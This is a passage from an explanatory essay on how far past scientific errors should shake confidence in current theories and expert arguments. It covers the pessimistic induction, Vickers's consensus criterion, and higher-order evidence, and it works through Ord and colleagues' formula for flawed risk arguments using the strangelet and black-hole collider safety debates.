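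Theories may also differ too much to generalise about. The philosopher John Norton argued in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no universal rule makes inductions good, and that each one depends on facts about its subject. We can infer from a few samples that all bismuth melts at 271°C, because samples of a chemical element are alike in this respect, but we can't infer from a few samples of wax that all wax melts at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. By this standard, a pessimist needs some fact that makes successful theories alike in the relevant respect, as samples of bismuth are. Laudan's list includes the ancient theory that an imbalance of four bodily fluids causes disease, and it is hard to see what we can infer from its failure about the germ theory, which has far better evidence.

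### Keeping the parts that worked

Many realists concede that past theories were false but argue that the parts responsible for their success have survived. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, among others, defend this view, which is called selective realism. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived the rejection of the ether because James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism reproduces them. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 seconds of arc per century of Mercury's orbital shift. Einstein kept that explanation and added one for the small remainder that Le Verrier had failed to explain.

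Stanford replies that such stories are easy to tell afterwards. We judge which parts of an old theory were true by what we believe now, then credit those same parts with its success. We need a way to pick out the reliable parts of today's theories in advance, and he says nobody has one.

Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, accepts much of selective realism but explains why it is hard to identify which parts of a theory its successes support. Someone who believes that all swans are white correctly predicts that the next swan they see in Urbino, Italy, will be white. But the prediction depends only on the claim that swans in Urbino are white, and the general belief is false because Australia has black swans. The observer can't tell from the successful prediction how much of the belief it supports.

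Past errors do suggest asking where a claim has passed its tests and whether the argument uses it somewhere else. The theory of heat conduction had done well in laboratories and in shallow ground near Edinburgh. Kelvin applied it to the whole interior of the Earth over tens of millions of years, where nobody had tested whether conduction was the only way heat moved. A reader in 1862 could have noticed that gap without knowing what was wrong.

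### How many alternatives are left?

Stanford's induction has a different problem. Even if scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives, it doesn't follow that there are any left to think of. Ruhmkorff compares this inference to concluding that there is probably a tiger nearby because people often fail to notice tigers.

He also argues that we'd expect to find cases like Stanford's whether the supply of serious alternatives is large or small. Darwin, Galton and Weismann proposed successive, conflicting theories of the same thing, so at most one of them could have been right. And when scientists replace a theory, they usually replace it with one that nobody had thought of when they first accepted the old one.

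The same history of failed theories can support opposite conclusions, depending on how many plausible theories there are. If there are only five and scientists have refuted four, the failures make the fifth more likely to be true. If there are thousands, four failures barely reduce the number of candidates. Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford has not shown which situation we are in, and he admits that realists haven't either.

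Other critics, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, point out that Stanford's evidence is mostly about individual scientists. Darwin missed an alternative, but other biologists found it within a few decades. A larger community with more time should miss fewer alternatives. This gives us some reason to trust the answers to old, heavily studied questions, but very little reason to trust the answers to new ones.

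Magnus adds that an alternative threatens a theory only if the evidence available at the time supports both equally well. In 1785 every object that physicists had measured moved too slowly for relativity to make a noticeable difference. If someone had proposed relativity then, physicists could reasonably have treated it as a fantasy. This is a fair defence of the physicists of 1785, but it is less useful to someone who has to rely on their theory. Newton's mechanics is still excellent for cannonballs, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to design a modern particle accelerator.

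### Claims that nearly all scientists accept

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, thinks we can identify, without assessing the evidence ourselves, many claims that will last as long as science does. A claim qualifies if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 percent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard.

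The best evidence in Vickers's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* comes from cases where a consensus formed before better instruments arrived. Vickers recounts that geologists agreed that continents move before instruments measured the movement directly, and that chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a hexagonal ring before microscopes could show one.

Alai asks why such agreement should be reliable. If scientists can reach 95 percent agreement partly by following one another, a good record so far may not continue. Vickers grants that the pressure to conform may be stronger now than before, but he ultimately relies on the record. How much that record proves depends on how many real tests it contains. Vickers lists 30 facts as examples. If one in ten claims that met the standard were false, 30 independent tests would all succeed only about 4 percent of the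 time, so 30 such successes would be good evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the failure rate were one in fifty, all 30 tests would succeed more often than not.

The diversity requirement has attracted the most criticism. Nearly all nineteenth-century physicists accepted claims that turned out to be false. Vickers, in *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, says they don't count as a counterexample because they were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. One of his reviewers, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, worries that this is circular, since we seem to need to know already which claims will last to tell how much diversity is enough. Vickers answers that he can make his standard demanding because it is meant to be sufficient, not necessary. He can, but if every consensus that fails can be ruled out afterwards as too narrow, the standard is guaranteed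 a perfect record, and that record is not evidence that the standard works.

The mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes is an awkward case for Vickers. Nobody polled the biologists who accepted that number, so he could say that agreement fell short of 95 percent or that the community was too small and too uniform. Either might be correct, but someone in 1950 deciding whether to trust the number would have had trouble working that out.

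Measuring agreement is hard even today. Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate a claim at their conferences, and he wants an institute that would survey scientists regularly. Such surveys need a plainly worded claim. Coda Story reports that an early trial involving the colour of grass produced almost worthless data because respondents started arguing about whether colour is a property of objects at all.

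Arguments about new technology will seldom meet Vickers's standard, though some of their premises can. By 1974 chemists agreed on a good deal about how chlorine reacts with ozone, but they would not have called it an established fact that spray cans were going to damage the ozone layer. Careful specialists nearly always attach caveats to predictions. The expert community may also be tiny, like the group that designed the Castle Bravo device in secret. Falling short of the standard does not count against such an argument, since the ozone argument was correct long before it could have met the standard. But readers have to judge the argument without the reassurance of a broad consensus.

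### "I would have believed it too"

Almost anyone who studied biology in 1940 would have believed that humans have 48 chromosomes. A modern reader would probably have believed it too, and so needs a reason to trust what their own teachers taught them.

This worry is based on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is rather than about the question itself. The philosopher David Christensen gives an example in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). A doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes a drug, and then a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The remark isn't evidence about the patient's illness, but the doctor knows that tired people make mistakes, and so should be less confident until rechecking the diagnosis.

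A tired doctor can't rule out a mistake by reviewing the symptoms and finding the reasoning sound, because bad reasoning would also seem sound to them. They have to set the reasoning aside for the moment and ask how often doctors in this condition are right. If they felt 95 percent sure but such doctors are right 70 percent of the time, they should be much less sure, even if the diagnosis happens to be correct.

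The thought "I would have believed what they believed" seems to work like the nurse's remark in a case described by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He had studied at Oxford, where most philosophers accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He realised that if he had gone to Harvard instead, he would probably have rejected it, and this disturbed him because he didn't think Oxford had given him better reasons.

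Roger White argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that discoveries like this are less damaging than they feel. Learning what caused a belief does not by itself show that the belief is unreliable. The traveller who trusted the station poster would, rightly, have believed in a different departure time if the poster had shown one. The traveller has a reason to worry only on learning that posters at that station are often out of date. Katia Vavova reaches a similar view in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), arguing that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think they are mistaken.

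Andreas Mogensen, in a 2016 paper on what he calls contingency anxiety, suggests that if these cases undermine our beliefs, they do so by revealing disagreement. Cohen's problem was that equally able people had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. This helps explain why the comparison with the past is usually weaker. The biology student of 1940 lacked evidence that a student has today. Seeing Tjio and Levan's photographs would probably have changed the student's mind, but their method of preparing cells did not exist yet.

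People in the past also thought their evidence was better than their predecessors', and they were often right. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a dreamer may be unable to tell that they are dreaming, but it doesn't follow that someone awake can't tell that they are awake. Still, the comparison with the past should worry us whenever we can't name anything we have that our predecessors lacked. We can name such an advantage for beliefs about chromosomes, but often not for a new argument about something nobody has observed.

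### Deferring to others or trusting one's own reasoning

If our own reasoning is fallible, one response is to rely on other people's. Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) argues that someone who disagrees with people at least as well placed to know should mostly set aside their own reasons and adopt the experts' view. From the outside, that person's judgement is one among many, and there is no special reason to expect it to be the accurate one.

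Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His main example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economists who criticised the bank, he had come to believe that it was creating too little money and that Japan was losing an enormous amount of growth as a result. A modest person would have said that an amateur could not know better than a central bank. In 2013 a new governor adopted a much looser policy, and Yudkowsky thinks the results proved the critics right.

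He thinks that before we defer to people, we should ask whether they or anyone else would gain by correcting their mistakes. He would not try to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because anyone who spotted a mistake could make money by correcting it, so obvious mistakes don't last. But the Bank of Japan's governors gained nothing personally from a better policy, and outsiders who saw the error had no way to profit by fixing it.

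Yudkowsky's example of the Bank of Japan is weaker support than it looks. He chose a case in which he thinks he was right, and the famous errors of experts give a distorted picture of how often outsiders beat them. Other things were also happening in Japan's economy after 2013, and inflation stayed below the bank's target for years. Cranks, too, tend to have an explanation for why the experts' incentives are bad.

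Deference protects people from their private mistakes but not from mistakes that everyone shares, and this weakness matters more here. In 1940, a biologist who adopted the average opinion of other biologists would have believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. If everyone defers, a shared error also becomes harder to find, because the people who notice something odd keep it to themselves.

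Part of the conflict goes away if we separate what someone should believe from what they should investigate and report. Someone who thinks they have found a flaw in a widely accepted argument can believe the experts are probably right and still describe the flaw as clearly as possible. Similarly, the liver researchers could have doubted their slides and still published their count.

### Doubt that is specific enough to act on

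Some people conclude from the history of error that any present claim might be overturned in a future scientific revolution. Vickers objects that we would then have to say we don't know that smoking causes cancer. Magnus makes a similar point about possibilities that future scientists might accept. We might one day wake up outside a computer simulation and learn that we had spent our lives in it. If we have to take seriously now whatever we might have to take seriously later, we can't rule out anything.

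General doubt about present beliefs also applies to the arguments for that doubt. In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi makes an argument about philosophy that parallels Stanford's induction about science. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their favourite theories. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, did not anticipate Robert Nozick's objection to the view that only pleasure matters. So present philosophers are probably missing serious objections too, and we shouldn't believe their theories. The view that we shouldn't believe our best scientific theories is a philosophical theory, so Mizrahi concludes that if Stanford's induction is good, we shouldn't believe that view either.

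This result doesn't show that our scientific theories are true. A sceptic could accept it and suspend judgement about both science and philosophy, but could then no longer use the induction to favour one conclusion over another.

A related complaint is that pessimists rely on present science when they call past theories false. We know there is no phlogiston only because we trust modern chemistry. Pessimists have a better answer to this complaint. At most one of several mutually incompatible theories can be true, so a series of four successful theories that all contradict each other contains at least three false ones. We can therefore conclude that successful theories have been false even if we are unsure about the latest one.

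General doubt is hard to use in practice because it doesn't favor either side of a dispute. In 1895 it would have counted as much against the geologists' estimates of the Earth's age as against Kelvin's.

Doubt becomes useful when it is tied to a particular kind of claim. Fahrbach cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies. Later studies that were at least as large and as well designed contradicted 16 percent of the earlier findings and reported weaker effects for another 16 percent. The contradicted findings included the claim that hormone pills protect menopausal women from heart disease. A doctor who reads about a promising new treatment can use figures like these to estimate how much to lower their confidence and to decide what to look for, such as a larger trial with a better control group.

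Doubt is more useful when it points to a particular assumption, as Perry's doubt about Kelvin did. Perry showed which way Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would move if that assumption was wrong, and what people would have to find out about rock to settle the question.

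## Estimating the chance that an argument is flawed

An expert's estimate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening holds only if the calculation behind it is right. Experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion calculations, so a realistic estimate has to allow for the chance that the expert is wrong. Ord and colleagues worked out how to do this in their 2008 paper on hidden flaws in risk estimates.

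### The formula

Let X mean that the disaster happens, A that the expert's argument is sound, and ¬A that it is not. If the disaster happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so we can add the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get

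P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The expert's report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument looks very solid and gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

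The risk is now one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the expert refined the estimate to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about a tenth of a percent. The formula also applies when an expert claims that something is impossible, in which case P(X|A) is zero but the second term remains.

Doubt affects less extreme arguments too. Suppose an argument gives its conclusion a 90 percent chance, a reader thinks the argument is 70 percent likely to be sound, and the reader would give the conclusion only a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The reader's overall estimate should be

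0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the probability the argument gives and the probability the reader would assign without it. If the latter were 50 percent, the result would be 78 percent.

A very small chance of error matters only when the stated probability is also very small. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction might raise a probability from 0.001 percent to 0.002 percent, which doubles the risk, or from 10 percent to 10.001 percent, which is a negligible change.

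### Theory, model and calculation

P(A) is easier to estimate if we consider separately the places where an argument can go wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, either Newton's or Einstein's. The astronomer then builds a model by choosing which other planets to include, what to neglect, and which positions, speeds and masses to use. Finally, the astronomer does the calculation. Parameter uncertainty covers only the positions, speeds and masses.

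If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, even if not true in every detail. P(C) isn't conditional on the theory because people are as likely to make arithmetic mistakes with a good theory as with a bad one. If the three probabilities are 99, 95 and 98 percent, the argument has about a 92 percent chance of being sound.

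Calculation errors can survive for years in work that people rely on. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

The line between theory and model is harder to draw, as Kelvin's error shows. Ord and colleagues also put the count of 48 human chromosomes under theory, though it was a mistaken observation. The label doesn't change P(A), but the kind of flaw determines which checks can find it. A second person who repeats the calculation may catch an arithmetic slip, but if they use the same model, they will miss any process it omits, such as the lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo.

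### How often careful work contains an unnoticed error

Nobody has measured P(¬A) for arguments in general, but researchers have measured several related things.

One way to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed is to look at how often journals retract articles. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, which found about 6 retractions per 100,000 articles. The analysis also used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed articles are never retracted.

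Retractions also include fraud, which is a different problem. Ord and colleagues cite a count in which unintentional errors accounted for 62 percent of retractions between 1982 and 2002. But in 2012, Ferric Fang and colleagues examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and attributed 21 percent to error and 67 percent to misconduct.

Hospital records give a rough idea of how often people make simple arithmetic mistakes when the stakes are high. Across several studies, about 5 percent of drug administrations involved an error, and 15 to 40 percent of those errors were wrong doses, so staff got the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*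 that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, which often leave a conclusion unchanged.

Physical constants provide a better test, because later measurements show how far off the earlier ones were. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values of constants with later values. They found that physicists had consistently understated their margins of error. In 1941, for instance, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin.

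In 2017 the physicist David Bailey made a similar comparison using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. If scientists stated their margins of error correctly and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often.

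These two studies come closest to measuring P(¬A), because they show how often experts overlook a source of error in work meant to be exact. But a measurement can be off by more than its stated margin of error without invalidating the arguments that use it, and Birge's figure was wrong by only about 1 part in 18,000. Comparing laboratories' results also cannot reveal an error that all of them make, and nobody knows how to convert an error rate for measurements into one for long arguments.

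All this makes it hard to defend a P(¬A) far below one in a thousand for a complicated, untested argument. The figure for a particular argument could be much higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from these studies.

### Strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb nuclei until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

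Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the usual reassurance that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it made might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up in its next collision. The collider's beams meet head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and it might survive.

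Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they made would end up in the gas that forms new stars. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, probably in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see so few supernovae that, by this reasoning, fewer than 1 in 10¹⁹ such collisions can make a dangerous strangelet. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below two in a billion per year. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years."

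The physicist Adrian Kent objected to both the assumptions and the conclusion. His *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) described possible flaws in such limits, though not in the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) added that the claim about 500 million years was wrong. If the risk were as high as the limit allows, the collider would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Over the ten years Brookhaven planned to run it, the limit was two in 100 million, or an expected 120 deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent stressed that this was an upper bound, not an estimate, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right.

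Brookhaven's own safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, combined theoretical arguments with evidence from the Moon and interstellar space. According to Kent, its first version said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years still left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such reassurances after he criticised them.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the annual risk that Dar and colleagues calculated. The 0.3 percent is the chance that the limit lacks support, not the chance of a disaster. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values at many steps, so a modest error in one step need not push the true risk above the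 limit.

Dar and colleagues were less cautious about a possibility that would have defeated their argument. If strangelets stop growing at about the mass of the Earth, they could destroy planets without visibly destroying stars. The researchers put the chance of this at about 1 in 10⁴⁹, because it would require extremely fine tuning of the theory's parameters. But they also called strange matter "incompletely understood", and nobody can be nearly that sure of a calculation about something they don't understand well.

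### A flaw, a repair and a flaw in the repair

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found another problem with arguments from survival. Observers can exist only on planets that have not been destroyed, so even if cosmic catastrophes were common, all observers would find that their own planet had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that catastrophes are rare.

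The flaw was narrower than Ord and colleagues suggest when they say that Brookhaven had already been running its collider for five years on the flawed safety case. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves say that we can look at other planets and old stars, whose destruction would not necessarily have prevented us from existing. They thought this evidence was completely useless for only one of the feared disasters. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see such a bubble before it reached them, so nobody can observe that one has destroyed other places.

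Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to put an upper limit on this risk. If catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions were at least a thousand times as likely as the collider to cause a catastrophe. Dividing the natural rate by a thousand gave a risk from colliders of at most one in a trillion per year.

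Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair contained a fundamental error. If a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after it forms, a late planet has the same chance as an early one of surviving its first few billion years, so we can't infer from the Earth's formation date how often catastrophes happen. This objection is good for asteroids and strangelets, but it seems weaker for a bubble of lower-energy space, which would also stop planets from forming later.

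Kent's second objection is harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only ten, not a thousand. To claim a risk of one in a trillion, Tegmark and Bostrom needed to show that the chance of those assumptions being right was far smaller than one in a trillion, and they had not done so.

Physicists kept finding gaps in published safety arguments, including one in an argument meant to repair an earlier gap. This record is a reason to assign a high P(¬A) to the next such argument. It provides little information about P(X|¬A), because none of the gaps was evidence that the collider was dangerous.

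### Black holes and arguments in layers

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes changes in the argument that black holes would pose no danger at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A 2003 CERN report replied that any black hole would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which physicists had predicted but never observed. The next year, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned that theory.

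CERN then commissioned a new study, Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). As Ord and colleagues explain, it contains three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- Several different physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would decay almost at once.
- If black holes were stable, those made by cosmic rays could be harmless while those made by the LHC were dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that black holes which don't decay would not lose their charge either.
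- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth during its natural lifetime or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense remnants of dead stars, much sooner than astronomers observe.

If each argument had a 1 percent chance of failing, even when the earlier ones had failed, all three would fail only one time in a million. But if physicists are wrong about why black holes decay, they may also be wrong about how black holes lose charge, so the second argument might be much less reliable once the first has failed. The third depends more on observed stars and less on the theory behind the first two, so it gives more independent support.

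Johnson also worries that the people best able to check such arguments have a stake in the experiment. Mangano worked at CERN, and Giddings was expecting to visit it. The CERN theorist John Ellis called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he also said people had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. These connections are a reason not to treat each new reassurance as an independent opinion, though they don't show that the physics is wrong.

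### When arguments share an assumption

Suppose two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

Now suppose they share an assumption that has an 8 percent chance of being false, and both fail if it is. The assumption accounts for eight of each argument's ten percentage points. In the other 92 percent of cases, each argument must fail about 2.2 percent of the time to make up the remaining two points. The chance that both fail is

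0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.0804

The second argument therefore reduces the risk of total failure from 10 percent to about 8 percent, not to 1 percent, and adding more arguments of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.001% |

At that point, testing the shared assumption is more useful than looking for a fourth argument. Shared assumptions can also be hard to spot. Kent notes that the theoretical and observational arguments about strangelets look separate, but the observational limits also depend on theory, so one theoretical mistake could affect both.

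Reviewers can all miss the same flaw too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, as saying that the designers and four later engineering reviews all missed "some very simple balance of forces". If each review had an independent 10 percent chance of missing the fault, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. More likely, the reviewers were looking for the same kinds of fault.

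Agreement between two arguments can be misleading even when they share no assumption. Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun, for example, matched by coincidence. But a reader can at least list the assumptions each argument depends on and check whether any appear on both lists.

### How likely is the conclusion if the argument fails?

P(X|¬A) is usually the hardest part of the formula to estimate. In the first example, a value of one in a thousand gave a total risk of one in a million. If the reader had chosen one in a million instead, the total would have been about two in a billion, only twice the expert's figure.

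Ord and colleagues use the LHC to show how much can depend on this choice. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given that the argument is flawed, must be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

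One could argue that it is not bold to assume a low chance of disaster if a safety proof fails, because the failure of a safety proof is not evidence of danger. In the strangelet case, Kent lists five things that must all be true for a disaster: stable strange matter exists, strangelets can be negative, the collider can make them, they survive, and they then start a runaway reaction. He thinks the last two would be plausible if the first three were true. If each of those three has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, their combined chance is 1 in 1,000, which is close to the limit Ord and colleagues set in the LHC example. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the combined chance is one in a million. Both estimates are guesses, and someone's reasons for preferring one of them could also be flawed.

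Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, as some critics point out. If an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 50 percent and the reader would otherwise have said 5 percent, doubting the argument lowers the reader's estimate. But if the argument puts the chance at one in a billion, nearly any other estimate will be higher, and if it puts the chance near 100 percent, nearly any other estimate will be lower. The formula therefore moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards whatever the reader would believe without the argument.

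### Would this method forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though we can't completely prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that nobody knows of a way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described a specific way it might do harm.

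They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The result is still

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

or one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The objection has more force against very strict safety standards. Kent compares British limits on radiation risks, which typically protect small groups of people, with the risk of killing everyone. He concludes that a consistent policy would require a risk of catastrophe well below one in 10¹⁵ per year. If P(¬A) is 1 in 10,000, P(X|¬A) would have to be below one in 10¹¹, which seems hard to justify.

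Kent accepts that strict standards might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he thinks people should see actual examples before concluding that the standards would stop all progress. He says more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the limits a great deal for Brookhaven's collider. He also accepts that research has a small chance of saving many lives, which should be weighed against the risk.

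In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by disputes about the risks of AI, Price (2023) considers where such probabilities could come from when there are no statistics. He uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had data from large trials, but the engineers were much closer, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Price concludes that when people have to decide, they can't avoid relying on experts' rough judgements. He similarly answers the objection that tiny probabilities would forbid everything by looking at the expertise of the people raising the concern. That helps to dismiss cranks, but it doesn't help to decide what to do when the experts disagree.

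### Long chains and several routes

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, which works out to 1.6 percent overall. Trump's win does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but the method has a problem. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown unusual strength, so his chance of surviving each later stage should be higher than 50 percent. If the chance is 50 percent at the first stage and 80 percent at each of the other five, the overall chance is 16 percent.

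In what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, people divide a claim into many steps, give each a modest probability without properly assuming that the earlier steps are true, and multiply them to get a tiny probability for the claim. They also forget that a conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false. If an argument has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is 26 percent. But if three independent arguments this strong support the same conclusion, the chance that at least one works is 60 percent.

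Routes can share steps, just as arguments that agree can. If all three routes depend on the same four steps and differ only in the last two, the chance that at least one works falls to 39 percent.

In the formula, P(X|¬A) includes the other routes to the conclusion. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of an argument's steps and treats the product as the probability of the conclusion has implicitly set P(X|¬A) to zero. Multiplying is still the right way to estimate the probability that the whole argument is sound, and it is a useful check on stories that seem convincing because they are detailed.

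### Small probabilities without new evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a related way of arguing, the "nontrivial probability gambit", which some longtermists use. Longtermism is the view that we should greatly prioritize improving the very distant future. Some of its defenders rely on the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for a very long time. When critics say the evidence for this is weak, longtermists sometimes reply that even a 1 percent chance that the claim is true is enough, because so many future lives are at stake.

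Thorstad replies that assigning a claim a 1 percent probability does not support it. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Anyone can invent such possibilities without limit, and since most of them exclude one another, nearly all must have extremely low probabilities. He would give the carol scenario less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Relying on several doubtful claims also makes a case much less probable. If it depends on five, and each has a 1 percent chance given the others, the whole case has one chance in ten billion.

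Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, says this misreads him. His point was that someone who is 99 percent sure of a model in which little is at stake can't ignore the remaining 1 percent if a great deal is at stake there. He was not trying to show that the probability is 1 percent. To reject the longtermist's conclusion for relying on an improbable claim, a critic has to show that the claim is extremely improbable, not just unlikely. He adds that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so neither side can demand that the other supply all the evidence. Another reply is that the carols are a poor comparison, because people want to avoid disasters and will try to make extinction less likely, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols.

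Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but as Thorstad points out, arithmetic can't supply the probability. Ord and colleagues' example has the same limitation. Retractions and physical constants provide some evidence that P(¬A) is at least one in a thousand, but Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for P(X|¬A) only as an illustration. Their calculation gives readers good reason not to rely on the report's estimate of one in a billion. To find out whether the risk is closer to one in a million, someone would have to study how the disaster could happen if the safety argument were wrong.

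## Reasoning when the true explanation may not have been thought of

A reader who doubts an argument has to ask how likely its conclusion would be if the argument failed. Someone comparing explanations of the same evidence has a similar problem, because the right explanation may not be among them. This possibility is serious because past scientists often missed explanations that their successors accepted. The usual rule for revising probabilities does not allow for it, and philosophers and economists disagree about how to account for it.

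### Why updating needs a complete list

Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees evidence E revises the probability of a hypothesis H like this:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of P(E|H) × P(H) over every hypothesis that might be true. If the sum leaves out a hypothesis, the remaining ones share all the probability, even if they are all false.

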